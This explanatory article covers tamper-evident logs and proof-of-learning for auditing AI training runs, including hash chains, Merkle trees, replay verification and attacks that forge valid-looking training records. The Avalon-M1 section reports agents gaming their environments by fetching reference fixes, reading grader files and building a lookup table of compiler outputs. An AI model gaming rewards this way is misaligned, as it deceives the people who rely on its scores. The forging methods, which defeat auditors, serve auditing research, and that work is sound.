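# Tamper-evident records and proofs of the experience used to train AI models

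## Commitments, hash chains and the claims a training record can support

A tamper-evident record is one in which other people can detect any later change. Such records already protect the certificates that identify websites and the encryption keys of messaging services. Researchers now apply the same tools to the training of AI models because the company that trains a model, the developer, holds nearly all the evidence of how it did so. The developer can publish a description of the data and simulations it used, but a regulator or independent examiner, the auditor, usually has no way to compare that description with what happened. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. A short published value can commit the developer to the contents of a record, and proofs can let an auditor check facts about the record, sometimes without seeing it.

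### How a model produces its own training data

Much of a language model's early training uses a fixed body of text, which a developer could in principle catalogue before starting. In reinforcement learning, however, most of the data is generated during training.

The model under training is the policy, a rule for choosing the next action. It acts in an environment, such as a game, a robot simulator, a web browser or a set of programming problems with automatic tests. At each step the policy receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and sometimes a reward, a number that scores the result. A rollout is the record of one attempt, from the first observation to the final reward. When a language model works on a maths problem, the observation is the problem plus the text written so far, each action is one more token (a word or piece of a word),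 and a checking program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

After a batch of rollouts, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The adjusted model then generates the next batch. Each batch therefore depends on the current weights, the random draws behind each action and the environment. The environment may be a learned model, called a world model, in which case software generates the surroundings as well as the actions. The developer holds the only copy of this experience, so an auditor has no independent original to check it against, and the developer has the most to gain from altering it.

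### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a string of bits of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, which is widely used, produces 32 bytes whether the input is a single reward or a terabyte of logs. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, require that the function be easy to compute and that nobody be able to find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same output. A brute-force search for a SHA-256 collision takes about 2^128 attempts, more than any computer could complete. Changing one character of the input changes about half the bits of the output, in no predictable pattern.

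A developer can use a hash function H to commit to data x by publishing c = H(x) today and revealing x later. Anyone can then hash x and compare the result with c. A good commitment is binding, meaning the developer cannot later produce a different x that matches c, and hiding, meaning c reveals nothing about x before the developer releases it. Binding follows from the difficulty of finding collisions in H.

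A hash alone does not hide x if x has few plausible values, as with the name of a game or the answer to a multiple-choice question. If x is a reward that can only be 0 or 1, the auditor can hash "0" and "1" and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a salt, a random string r, and publishes c = H(r ‖ x), where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. To open the commitment, the developer reveals both r and x.

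Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, an internet standard for revealing chosen fields of a signed document, recommend at least 128 random bits per salt. They require a fresh salt for every item, because opening one item reveals its salt and would make any other item with the same salt easier to guess. With separate salts for each field, a developer could open a rollout's reward without revealing its text. The number of rollouts also hints at how much computing a run used. To hide the number of items, the standard recommends adding decoys, which are hashes that correspond to no real item.

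### Hash chains

A commitment fixes one item. A training run produces a long sequence of them, and the order matters. Before computers, as Haber and Stornetta recall, inventors dated their ideas in notebooks with numbered, sewn-in pages, where a missing or inserted page would show. A hash chain does the same for digital entries. Each entry includes the hash of everything before it:

C₁ = H(C₀ ‖ X₁), C₂ = H(C₁ ‖ X₂), and so on up to C₈ = H(C₇ ‖ X₈),

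where X₁ to X₈ are eight logged rollouts and C₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the developer gives the auditor C₈ and later changes the reward in the third rollout from 0 to 1. C₃ now comes out differently. C₃ is part of the input to C₄, so C₄ changes as well, and the difference runs on to the end. The auditor, who has kept nothing but the 32 bytes of C₈, recomputes the chain and finds that the last value does not match.

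### Merkle trees

A hash chain takes little computation to write but much more to check. To show that an entry belongs to the chain, the developer has to supply every link between that entry and the published value. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculated that proving a single event is in a log of 80 million would take an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB. Their alternative needed about 3 KB for the same proof.

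It rests on the Merkle tree, which hashes items in pairs and not in a line. For eight rollouts, h1 to h8 are the hashes of the individual salted rollouts, h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 joined together, and so on up to a single value, the Merkle root:

```
                  root
              /          \
        h1234              h5678
        /    \             /    \
     h12      h34       h56      h78
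     / \      / \       / \      / \
   h1   h2  h3   h4   h5   h6  h7   h8
```

The developer publishes only the root. To prove later that the third rollout belongs to the set, it hands over that rollout, its salt and the Merkle path, which consists of the three sibling hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes the rollout with its salt to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the published root, the rollout was in the set when the developer published. The path does not reveal the contents of the other seven rollouts, provided that they are salted too. If the fourth had no salt, for example, the auditor could use h4 to test guesses about its contents.

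Doubling the number of items adds one hash to the path. Thirty doublings give 2^30, or 1,073,741,824 items, so membership in a set of about a billion rollouts takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, 960 bytes in all. (Crosby and Wallach's proofs are bulkier because they also cover the path to the newest entry in the log.)

In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling put a 0x00 byte in front of each item and a 0x01 byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. Without the different prefixes, someone could join two inner hashes and pass the result off as an item in the log.

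The tree also lets the developer prove with little data that a log has only grown. Suppose the developer published h1234 as the root when the log held four rollouts, and later publishes the root for eight. The developer then sends the auditor one more hash, h5678. Combining h1234 with h5678 yields the new root, so the first four rollouts must be the same as before. Other sizes can need more hashes. Going from three entries to seven takes four, and the maximum for a log of a billion entries is 31.

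### Why outsiders must hold the published values

All of this assumes that the auditor holds a genuine earlier value to compare against. A developer that keeps the only copy of the log can change the third rollout, recompute every later hash in moments and present a consistent chain. Crosby and Wallach, who treat the keeper of the log as untrusted, conclude that a log nobody audits is not tamper-evident. If the keeper knows that no one will check a given commitment, it can change the entries under that commitment without being detected.

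Haber and Stornetta faced the same difficulty with a dishonest time-stamping service. In their first scheme, the certificate for each document contains hashes from the previous customer's request, and each customer also learns who came next. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert it into certificates that other people already hold. Its only remaining way to cheat would be to invent a chain of fake certificates longer than the most suspicious challenger would check. Their other scheme needs no central service. The document's hash seeds a random-number generator, which selects k people from a public list, and all of them must sign. If one person in ten is willing to cheat and k is 40, a forger would need about 10^40 tries to find a document whose hash selects only accomplices.

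A simpler method is to print the chain's current hash in a newspaper, because nobody can recall every copy. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has run a chain based on these ideas since 1995 and prints its current hash in the New York Times.

An outside timestamp shows that data existed by a certain date, but not that it was new then. A developer could spend a month altering its rollouts before stamping them, and the timestamp would still be valid. Early, frequent timestamps help. Haber and Stornetta give the example of a company that stamps all its documents on the day it creates them. By the time anyone knows which ones are incriminating, it is too late to alter them. Similarly, a developer that published a root after every training step would have to decide which rollouts to falsify before it knew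 how the model would turn out.

A further problem with publishing to several people is that they may not all see the same thing. Certificate Transparency is a system of public, append-only logs of the certificates browsers use to identify websites, so that site owners can spot one issued in their name by mistake or fraud. Each log's operator periodically signs the current size and root of its tree. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator can show inconsistent trees to different users, and that the protocol's own checks do not catch this unless the users compare what they received.

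Users can leave the comparing of roots to witnesses, independent parties that sign a log's new root only after checking that it extends every root they signed before. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one honest witness is enough to show that a log only grows, while catching a split view takes several. Suppose users accept a root only when 10 of 15 witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need 20 signatures between them, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. The post describes a network of 15 such devices held by trusted custodians. One team was behind all of them, so the network was less independent than one run by 15 separate organisations, and the post calls for more organisations to join. Companies can also appoint a named outside auditor. *Auditing Key Transparency*, by Galicer, Meunier and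 Lewi, describes the system WhatsApp used when it had the internet company Cloudflare audit its directory of encryption keys.

There is good evidence that outside checking works. On 30 June 2021 a certificate log named Yeti 2022 published a root that did not match its entries. A monitoring program run by the engineer Andrew Ayer detected the mismatch by recomputing the root from 65,569,149 entries. Ayer explains in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) that one bit had flipped in the hash of one entry, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The operator could not repair the log, because that would have required finding a certificate whose hash equalled the corrupted value, which SHA-256 makes infeasible.

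The same strictness punishes honest mistakes. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures of these logs between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In four cases the operator had signed inconsistent roots, as it would in a deliberate split view. The causes were mundane. One operator had reused a key for a test log, another had connected a test log to live storage, and a third had botched a recovery. A mismatch proves that the record failed, but not that anyone cheated. Any rule about training logs would have to specify what a developer does after an honest failure.

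If someone breaks a hash function, every timestamp that depends on it becomes doubtful, including old ones. Haber and Stornetta's solution is to timestamp the old certificates again with a newer function before the old one is broken. This is a sensible precaution for training records that may have to remain reliable for years, because AI is advancing quickly in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that one of its models had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of the cipher AES. Neither HAWK nor AES is a hash function, and the attacks affected no system in use. By December, The Wall Street Journal's *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday* (2026) was reporting that prominent people in cybersecurity were worried about the tools that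 protect digital currencies.

### Five claims about a training record

Even if a developer properly salts its rollouts, publishes a root after every step and collects signatures from witnesses, these tools establish only one of the several things an auditor might want to know.

- Integrity: nobody has altered the record since the developer committed to it.
- Origin: the items came about as stated, for example because this policy produced them in this environment.
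- Use: the developer trained the model on these items.
- Completeness: the developer trained the model on nothing else.
- Content: the items have the properties that the developer states.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The claims cannot be ordered so that each implies the ones before it, since a developer could lie about where the logged items came from and still train on all of them and nothing else. It is easy to move from one claim to the next without noticing, and the eight maths rollouts show where evidence for one does not establish the next.

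A tamper-evident log can show that its records are unchanged without showing where they came from. An employee could write eight worked solutions by hand, format them as rollouts with a reward of 1 each, and publish the root. Every Merkle path would check out and every witness would sign, even though no policy produced the solutions. Witnesses do not inspect a log's contents, and Crosby and Wallach note that a malicious user can always insert garbage; they guarantee only that later changes to it can be detected. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which applies a hash chain to a real reinforcement learning run, similarly warns that even an intact chain and a replay that exactly regenerates the stored record do not establish that the claimed training procedure produced it.

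Suppose instead that the policy did generate all eight rollouts in the stated environment, and the developer can prove it. The developer could still set them aside and update the weights on a different batch, perhaps one that works better and would be harder to defend. The claim that the rollouts were used for the update would then be false, even though the claim about their origin is true. A log of rollouts doesn't link them to the change in the weights, so evidence of use has to come from the training computation itself.

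A developer that trains on all eight logged rollouts may also train on a thousand that it never logged, or run another round of training after closing the log. Its record would satisfy use but fail completeness. Certificate Transparency addresses a similar problem by letting browsers refuse certificates that do not appear in a log, which gives issuers a strong reason to log them. Training has no equivalent, because an update computed from an unlogged rollout changes the weights just as well as any other, and the finished model carries no record of what it was trained on. Completeness is therefore probably the hardest of the five claims to support, since it concerns training that left no entry in the log.

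Finally, suppose the log is complete, and the developer states that none of the problems comes from a public exam on which it will later advertise the model's score. If the fifth rollout is in fact an exam problem, the first four claims still hold but the statement about content is false, and nobody outside can tell, because they see only salted hashes of the rollouts. An extension devised by Crosby and Wallach partly helps. Each node of the tree also carries a summary of what lies below it, such as the highest reward or a flag, which lets the keeper of the log prove that a list of flagged entries leaves none out. If every exam problem were flagged, the developer could prove how many there were. However, the scheme trusts whoever inserts an entry to flag it correctly, and here that is the developer. An auditor could ask to read the rollouts, but the developer would then have to reveal them.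 A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, could in principle avoid this, provided that someone can define "exam problem" precisely enough for a program to test.

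## A hash-chained log of a reinforcement learning run

Liu Hung Ming, of the company PARRAWA AI, built such a log for *Auditability Is Not One Property*. The log records every step a set of small policies took during training and every change to their weights. The paper is mainly about whether simple rules can describe what a trained policy does, and the log lets readers trace each rule back to recorded behaviour.

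Logs of AI development can be much coarser than this. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a log in which each entry records an event, such as a deployment approval, with the time, the model and dataset identifiers, some free-form details and the hashes that link it to neighbouring entries. An auditor can use these entries to reconstruct a model's history between two dates, but an entry that names a dataset contains nothing the auditor could rerun. A log of every training step makes a rerun possible but takes far more space.

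### What an entry contains

The policies learned two standard control tasks. In CartPole, a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and gets a reward of 1 for each step, up to 500. In Acrobot, it swings a two-jointed arm up to a target height and loses a point for each step it needs, also up to 500. For each task, the study trained three versions of the policy with each of eight random seeds. The first version used ordinary reinforcement learning. The second added a program that derived rules from the log without affecting training, and the third let such rules restrict the policy's actions. Each version had 300 rollouts per seed, for a total of 7,200 per task.

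Each step of each rollout produced an entry with the fields below. The values illustrate a CartPole step in which the pole leans slightly to the right and the policy pushes the cart right.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation (cart position, cart speed, pole angle, pole's turning speed) | 0.020, 0, 0.030, 0 |
| Action | 1 (push right) |
| Reward | 1 |
| Next observation | 0.020, 0.195, 0.030, −0.283 |
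| Terminated | no (the pole is still up) |
| Truncated | no (the rollout is under 500 steps) |
| Reset seed | 110007 |

The reset seed fixes the random starting position of the rollout. After each rollout, the training algorithm changed the weights, and the log gained an update entry. The entry contains the step number, a hash of the gradient (the numbers the algorithm uses to work out how to change each weight), and the hashes of the checkpoints before and after the change.

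A log for a language model must define the policy's actions more carefully. Coding agents also call the model to summarise long conversations or update a memory, and a plain log of the traffic mixes those calls with the policy's work on the task. In *Train What You Deploy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) switched off these side calls. For each turn, they recorded the exact prompt tokens, the tokens the policy sampled, the probability of each sampled token and the reason the turn ended. They trained only on tokens they could trace to the policy. A gradient computed from the full responses instead was about 2.8 times as large and nearly at right angles to theirs (a cosine of 0.076). A log that doesn't separate the policy's tokens from the rest can therefore misdescribe what the model learned from, even if nobody has altered the log.

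### Replaying the environment

To check a rollout, a verifier program restarts the environment from the recorded seed and feeds it the recorded actions. Every resulting observation, reward and end-of-rollout flag must match the log bit for bit. An early version of the verifier compared only summary statistics, which could match even when individual entries were wrong.

Before this study, *Reliable validation of Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Müller-Brockhausen, Plaat and Preuss, 2022) had proposed replay as a way for reviewers to check published results without a large computing cluster. Its method stores only the starting configuration and the actions, because a deterministic environment regenerates everything else. For a million steps of the Atari game Pong, with images as observations, this cut the log from about 95 GB to 7.5 MB. Replaying a million steps of CartPole took 13 seconds,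 or 0.68% of the 1,907 seconds that training took. The worst case among the paper's environments, a version of the game Breakout, took 22% of the training time.

An auditor could therefore check every transition with much less computation than the run took, provided that the environment behaves identically each time. Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues found that 5 of 100 replays in BipedalWalker, a simulated walking robot, came out differently because of rounding errors. A test that requires an exact match would reject those rollouts even if the developer had logged them honestly. An auditor would also normally use different machines from the developer, and *Auditability Is Not One Property* does not test replay across different hardware.

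On the hardware it used, the study found no mismatches. The logs held 1,725,655 records for CartPole and 2,544,513 for Acrobot, and every hash chain was valid. The verifier made 1,122,403 replay checks on the CartPole logs and 1,742,570 on the Acrobot logs. There were fewer checks than records, probably because the ordinary and rule-observing versions were identical, so one replay covered both.

The study also changed the reward in the first record of a copied log without updating the hashes, and the verifier rejected the copy at step 1. This is about the easiest forgery to catch, since a competent forger would also recompute the hashes. Replay helps defend against that by limiting the forger to transitions that the environment would really produce. For the CartPole entry above, the environment returns a reward of 1, so a log with a 0 there fails the replay even if the forger has rebuilt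 the whole chain.

### Choosing what to hash

A hash is computed from a record's exact bytes, so the same information written in two ways gets two different hashes. For example, `{"action":1,"reward":1}` and `{"reward": 1.0, "action": 1}` describe the same event but differ in field order, spacing and number format, any one of which changes the hash. The developer and auditor therefore need a canonical format, a set of rules that allows only one way to write each entry. The RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* provides one for JSON, the text format in this example, by sorting the fields and fixing how each value is written.

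*Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) applies similar rules to a log of a robot's information about its surroundings. The format sorts the fields, drops spare whitespace, rejects infinite and undefined numbers, and excludes each entry's own hash from the data being hashed. In tests on 103 simulated runs of a humanoid robot, every log replayed to the exact final state and the verifier caught all 412 deliberate corruptions. The logs were only 1.72% larger than plain ones. Writing 500 entries took 52 seconds because the software checked the whole existing chain before adding each one. For a training log with millions of entries, the software would have to limit this check to the newest link.

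Small differences in how programs format text before hashing it can cause false alarms. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracks changes to a public registry of tools for AI models. One program in the study stripped whitespace from descriptions before hashing them, but the checking program did not, which led to 34 false reports of changed text in 781 cases.

The reinforcement learning log had a similar fault. Its first format included a side counter and a label in the hash of each update, although neither affected training, so two runs that made identical changes to identical weights had different hashes. This undermined one of the study's checks, which relied on an exact match between runs with and without the program deriving the rules to show that the program had not disturbed training. The repaired format hashes only the step number, the gradient hash and the two checkpoint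 hashes, so the hashes of those runs now match.

But the hash doesn't protect fields it leaves out, as *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) points out for business databases. If a developer excludes timestamps because they differ between otherwise identical runs, it can later change the timestamps without detection. One solution is to keep two hashes for each entry, one over every field to detect edits and one over only the core fields to compare runs. The developer should also commit to the format before training starts. Otherwise it could find fields in the finished log that it wants to alter and declare them irrelevant.

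### Whether the logger was honest

The formal definition of a passed audit in *Auditability Is Not One Property* states that passing does not establish whether the logger was honest during training. A developer could write a short script that balances the pole, or take a policy it had trained elsewhere, and run it in CartPole with known seeds. The environment would return real observations and rewards, and the log would replay perfectly, because replay starts from the recorded actions and does not check how they were chosen. During training, a policy picks its actions partly at random, so an auditor would need the policy's weights at that moment and the state of the random-number generator to work out which actions it would have taken, and replay recovers neither.

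Video games have the same difficulty. Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues describe how the leaderboards of the racing game TrackMania store each player's inputs and replay them to check the submitted time. A successful replay proves that those inputs produce that time, but not whether a person or a program pressed the keys. Determining that requires further investigation of the inputs.

The update entries are even weaker evidence, because replaying the environment does not check them. A dishonest developer could fill the gradient field with 32 random bytes. An auditor who has the checkpoints can hash them and compare, but a match shows only that these are the checkpoints the developer recorded, not that training on the logged rollouts turned one into the next.

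The study ran its checks after training and deposited the full archive (584 files, 4.7 GB) on 23 September 2026. The deposit is therefore no evidence of what happened to the files between training and that date.

### Inspecting the training material

An accurate log can still be a record of bad training. The logs of the eight ordinary Acrobot policies passed every check, but all eight policies scored −500, the worst possible result, when each took its highest-rated action. Somebody has to look at training material to find out whether it is any good, and two teams have described how they examined their own.

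Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 environments. They audited the rollouts every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. For each session, they extracted the tool results, rewards, errors and reason for stopping. They searched for events that should be impossible, such as a session with two final results, and for suspicious commands, such as reading the grader's files. They also counted the sessions that crashes had destroyed. They looked for identical scores across many sessions, which usually meant that a constant answer was earning credit. For the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, they rebuilt the submitted work to see what it actually did. They confirmed each finding in the raw event logs before acting on it.

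Sixty environments leaked some form of the reference answer to the model, most often through feedback text. In a set of programming tasks, the team removed the official fix from the project's history, but a later audit of 66 sessions showed that the model had downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub in 24 of them. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. In another environment, where the task was to write a compiler, one agent used an existing compiler to build a table of correct outputs. It scored 1,247, while the best legitimate attempt scored 289. Over the whole run, the team merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

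A hash chain would have preserved all of these rollouts but would not have exposed the compiler trick. Replay would not have exposed it either, because the environment did return that reward for those actions and would do so again. The 305 fixes also complicate replay, because an auditor has to run each rollout in the version of the environment that produced it. Each log entry would therefore have to identify that version. The CartPole log could leave this out because its environment stayed the same.

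Before training, Li and colleagues checked for faults in TMax, a public collection of computer-terminal tasks, each with a software setup, a test of the starting state and a test of the result. They started all 14,601 environments and ran the first test. About 1,000 (6.9%) were invalid, and most of these (5.9% of the total) failed that test. The team retried failures that looked like temporary infrastructure errors and removed environments whose failures were permanent. During training, it inserted the final test only after the agent had finished, so that the agent could not read it. Zarov and colleagues separately report that 982 TMax tasks needed programs that were missing. The two counts are close, but they may not cover the same tasks.

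Faults like these waste computing time and also distort training. If an environment breaks and returns a score of 0, the training algorithm treats the 0 as a real outcome and makes the policy's actions less likely, even if they were correct. Zarov and colleagues add that these false zeros tend to follow particular behaviours, so they bias what the model learns as well as adding noise.

Both teams checked their own work, so outsiders have to trust their reports. If a developer committed to a log and let an auditor read the rollouts, the auditor could repeat the searches and use the hashes to confirm that nobody had removed unfavorable sessions after the commitment.

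### Which of the five claims the log supports

The log gives strong evidence of integrity once an outsider holds its hashes. Its evidence of origin covers only the environment's part, showing that the recorded actions, starting from the recorded seed, lead to the recorded observations and rewards. This is harder to check for a language model that searches the live web or works against a clock, as the Avalon-M1 agents did, because the auditor would need a record of every outside response. A learned world model needs extra fields in the log. The log provides no evidence about content by itself, only a fixed record that someone can inspect.

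The update entries would have to provide the evidence for use and completeness. The checkpoint hash at the end of each update should equal the one at the start of the next, and the last should match the hash of the released model. An auditor can check this almost instantly, and a mismatch between entries would show that the weights had changed between them. But a developer could take a thousand unlogged training steps between two checkpoints and record them as a single update, and the hashes would still match. To rule that out, the auditor has to rerun the update from the logged rollouts and check whether it produces the recorded checkpoint.

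## Proof-of-learning and the re-running of training steps

Proof-of-learning, a protocol that Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), checks recorded checkpoints by rerunning the training between them. They designed it so that the owner of a stolen model could prove who had trained it, and so that a company that spreads its training over other people's machines could check that those machines had done the work. In both cases the cheater has no genuine training log to start from. A dishonest developer facing an auditor usually has one, which makes cheating much easier.

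### The log and the acceptance test

During training, the developer records:

- a checkpoint of the weights every k steps;
- the indices of the data items in each batch;
- a hash of each batch, which the paper calls a signature;
- the settings for each step, such as the learning rate, which controls how far an update moves the weights.

The developer encrypts the log so that only the auditor can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The data can stay private until the auditor asks for particular batches. By then the developer can no longer invent batches to fit its checkpoints, because the invented batches would not match the hashes in the log.

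To check a segment of the run, the auditor loads the checkpoint Wₜ, applies the next k updates using the recorded batches and settings, and arrives at weights W′ₜ₊ₖ. The segment passes if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ,

where Wₜ₊ₖ is the next checkpoint in the log, d is a measure of distance (the ordinary Euclidean one, for example) and δ is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate.

The auditor also has to check the weights at the start of the log. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps accurately and claim that the stolen weights were randomly initialized. The auditor therefore runs a statistical test of whether the first weights look like random draws from the distribution the developer named. On average, weights failed this test after seven updates to one image classifier and after a single update to another. A developer that starts from an existing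 model has to supply a separate proof for that model. Reinforcement learning of a language model normally starts from a pretrained one, so the chain of proofs would have to cover pretraining too.

### How much difference to tolerate

The test needs a tolerance because GPUs rarely repeat a long computation exactly. They round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from the left gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. The differences in training are far smaller, but they build up because every update starts from the result of the previous one.

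Jia and colleagues measured the error from rerunning training on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) of 390 steps. They expressed the error as a fraction of the distance between two models trained separately from different random starts. Rerunning ResNet-20 one step at a time gave an error of about 0.001. Rerunning all 78,000 steps in one go, from the same initial weights and with the same batches, gave an error of 0.955, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. Software settings that force deterministic operations reduced this to 0.569, but they slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and did not reduce the error for ResNet-50.

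An auditor therefore has to check short segments, starting each from a recorded checkpoint so that errors cannot accumulate. The threshold δ must be larger than the worst error of an honest rerun and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. Jia and colleagues found a large gap between these two values, even with one checkpoint per epoch.

### Which steps to check

The auditor saves work by checking only some of the segments. Jia and colleagues recommend checking the Q largest updates in each epoch, because a forger will probably have to make a big jump somewhere. They tested this on a spliced log, made by a forger who trains a stolen model for one more epoch, briefly trains a new model from a random start, and joins the two logs. Every step is genuine except the one at the join, where the weights jump about as far as the distance between two unrelated models. Checking the largest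 update in each epoch finds this jump. The same number of random checks would find it with a probability of 1 in 390.

A forger who knows Q can get around this by adding Q real but enormous updates to each epoch, so that the jump is no longer among the largest. The paper suggests also checking some updates at random and periodically testing the model's performance, which such enormous updates would probably ruin.

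Saving the weights less often reduces storage but increases the computing needed for checks. Checking one step per epoch means rerunning only 200 of the 78,000 steps, but the developer has to save the weights after every step. If the developer saves them once per epoch, each segment is a whole epoch, and checking one segment per epoch means repeating the entire run.

The auditor also sees a lot of the training data. The paper gives the expected share of the dataset that the auditor receives as 1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E, where S is the number of steps in an epoch and E is the number of epochs. For the 200-epoch runs above, checking one step per epoch would reveal about 40% of the data, and checking one ten-step segment per epoch would reveal more than 99%. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for private data and suggest cryptographic methods that would let the two sides compute the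 updates jointly, with added overhead.

### Why forging seemed expensive

A thief who has only the final weights could try to construct a log backwards. To undo one update, the thief needs earlier weights Wₜ₋₁ that satisfy

Wₜ₋₁ − η∇L(Wₜ₋₁) = Wₜ,

where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient. The gradient depends on the unknown Wₜ₋₁, so the thief has to guess a value, compute the gradient there, see how far off the result is and adjust the guess. Each guess costs at least one gradient computation, which is about what an ordinary training step costs. A backward log of the same length is therefore at least as expensive as honest training.

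The thief could try to save work by taking fewer, larger steps, but in tests on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the errors grew quickly within a few steps once the learning rate was above 0.0001. The backward path also has to end at weights that look random. Jia and colleagues trained models for 50 steps and then ran 50 steps backwards, but the weights they reached failed the test for a random start.

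They presented the claim about the computation required as a conjecture because they knew of no way to prove it. The claim covers only this kind of numerical inversion. Other researchers later found forgeries that pass the check and take less computation than honest training.

### Valid logs that are not true

A developer that has trained a model can edit its genuine log without reconstructing anything. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied a developer that must remove one person's data and retrain without it. Instead of retraining, the developer could replace every logged batch that contained the data with one that would have produced nearly the same update, and leave the checkpoints unchanged. The edited log passes verification even though the person's data did shape the model.

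Such replacements exist because an update depends only on the average gradient over a batch, and many different batches have almost the same average. Suppose that updates from single items have mean μ and total variance σ². The probability that a random batch of b items gives an update at least ε away from μ is then at most σ²/(bε²). This bound shrinks as batches get larger, so two random large batches are likely to give updates within 2ε of each other. Thudi and colleagues prove that for any positive threshold, there are datasets that a developer could replace in the log with a completely different dataset.

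They also tried this on a small digit classifier. For each batch that contained the unwanted image, they drew random batches without it, computed the update from each and kept the one closest to the original update. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights were within about 10⁻⁶ of the recorded ones. The error stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew every replacement from a pool of only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset. They do not regard this as an attack on proof-of-learning as originally intended, because a model thief has no log to edit. But an auditor of AI training has to worry about the developer, who does have a log and could edit it.

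*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) extended the method to nearly every item in a training set. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri imagined an outsider using a statistical test to show that a model was trained on a certain item, and the developer responding with a log in which the item never appears. They counted such a log as valid if it led to almost the same weights and did not change the results of standard tests for whether an item was used in training. They could produce valid logs for at least 98.8% of the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

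The method fails for outliers, because no combination of the other items gives a similar gradient. A developer would therefore probably find it easy to hide one of many similar maths problems and harder to hide a rollout unlike all the others. But these experiments used image classifiers, and nobody in this line of work tested reinforcement learning.

With a strict threshold, an auditor could detect the replacement of a whole batch but might miss the removal of a single item. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) compared the errors of forged batches with those of honest reruns. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times as large as any honest error, in both 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. When the forger replaced one item in a hundred and training used bfloat16, a low-precision number format, the errors were sometimes no larger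 than honest ones and otherwise about ten times as large.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes between a faithful record, whose declared data and code produce the declared weights, and a unique one, which has no equally valid alternative. Rerunning segments of training tests faithfulness. The report proposes additional constraints on training to support uniqueness, such as a random data order that the developer could not have chosen. This idea comes from proof-of-training-data, a successor to proof-of-learning.

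### Making two runs match exactly

Thudi and colleagues' proof assumes that the auditor must always allow some error. If two runs could match exactly, a replacement batch that gives nearly the same update would no longer pass. The developer would have to retrain from that batch onwards. If it did so for every batch containing the unwanted item, the new log would accurately record the training.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved such matches between different types of GPU. In their setting, a client pays a company to train a model and can later ask an auditor to repeat the whole run. Even with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings, three types of Nvidia GPU produced different models. These GPUs divide the same calculation differently among their processors and have different memory delays,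 and both differences change the order of additions.

The rounding errors first appear in the last digits of a number, so Srivastava and colleagues compute each layer of the network in 64-bit arithmetic and round the result to 32 bits. This usually removes the difference between machines. It fails when two machines get results on either side of a rounding boundary, and the two runs then diverge. For example, if the machines were rounding to whole numbers, 2.4999 would become 2 and 2.5001 would become 3.

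In their solution, the developer logs which way it rounded. If the developer rounded 2.4999 down to 2, the auditor also rounds its own 2.5001 down to 2. The auditor must not copy every decision, though. If the developer rounded 2.9999 up to 3, an auditor with 3.0001 that also rounded up would get 4. The developer therefore marks results that are already close to a rounded value as "ignore", and the auditor rounds those normally.

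With these logs, every pairing of the three GPU types produced identical weights, both for a complete training run of ResNet-50 and for further training of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Rounding without the logs did not produce identical weights. The method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. For GPT-2, the logs took about 20 MB per step. The auditor needed only around 20 corrections per step, so nearly all of the stored decisions were unnecessary, but nobody yet knows how to predict which ones will be needed.

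The developer could abuse the log by choosing the rounding directions it records to steer the final model. If n results fall close enough to a rounding boundary, the developer can choose among 2ⁿ models. All of these models come from the declared data and settings. Srivastava and colleagues found that hardware differences changed the model much less than the order of the data did. They conclude that a developer could not plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

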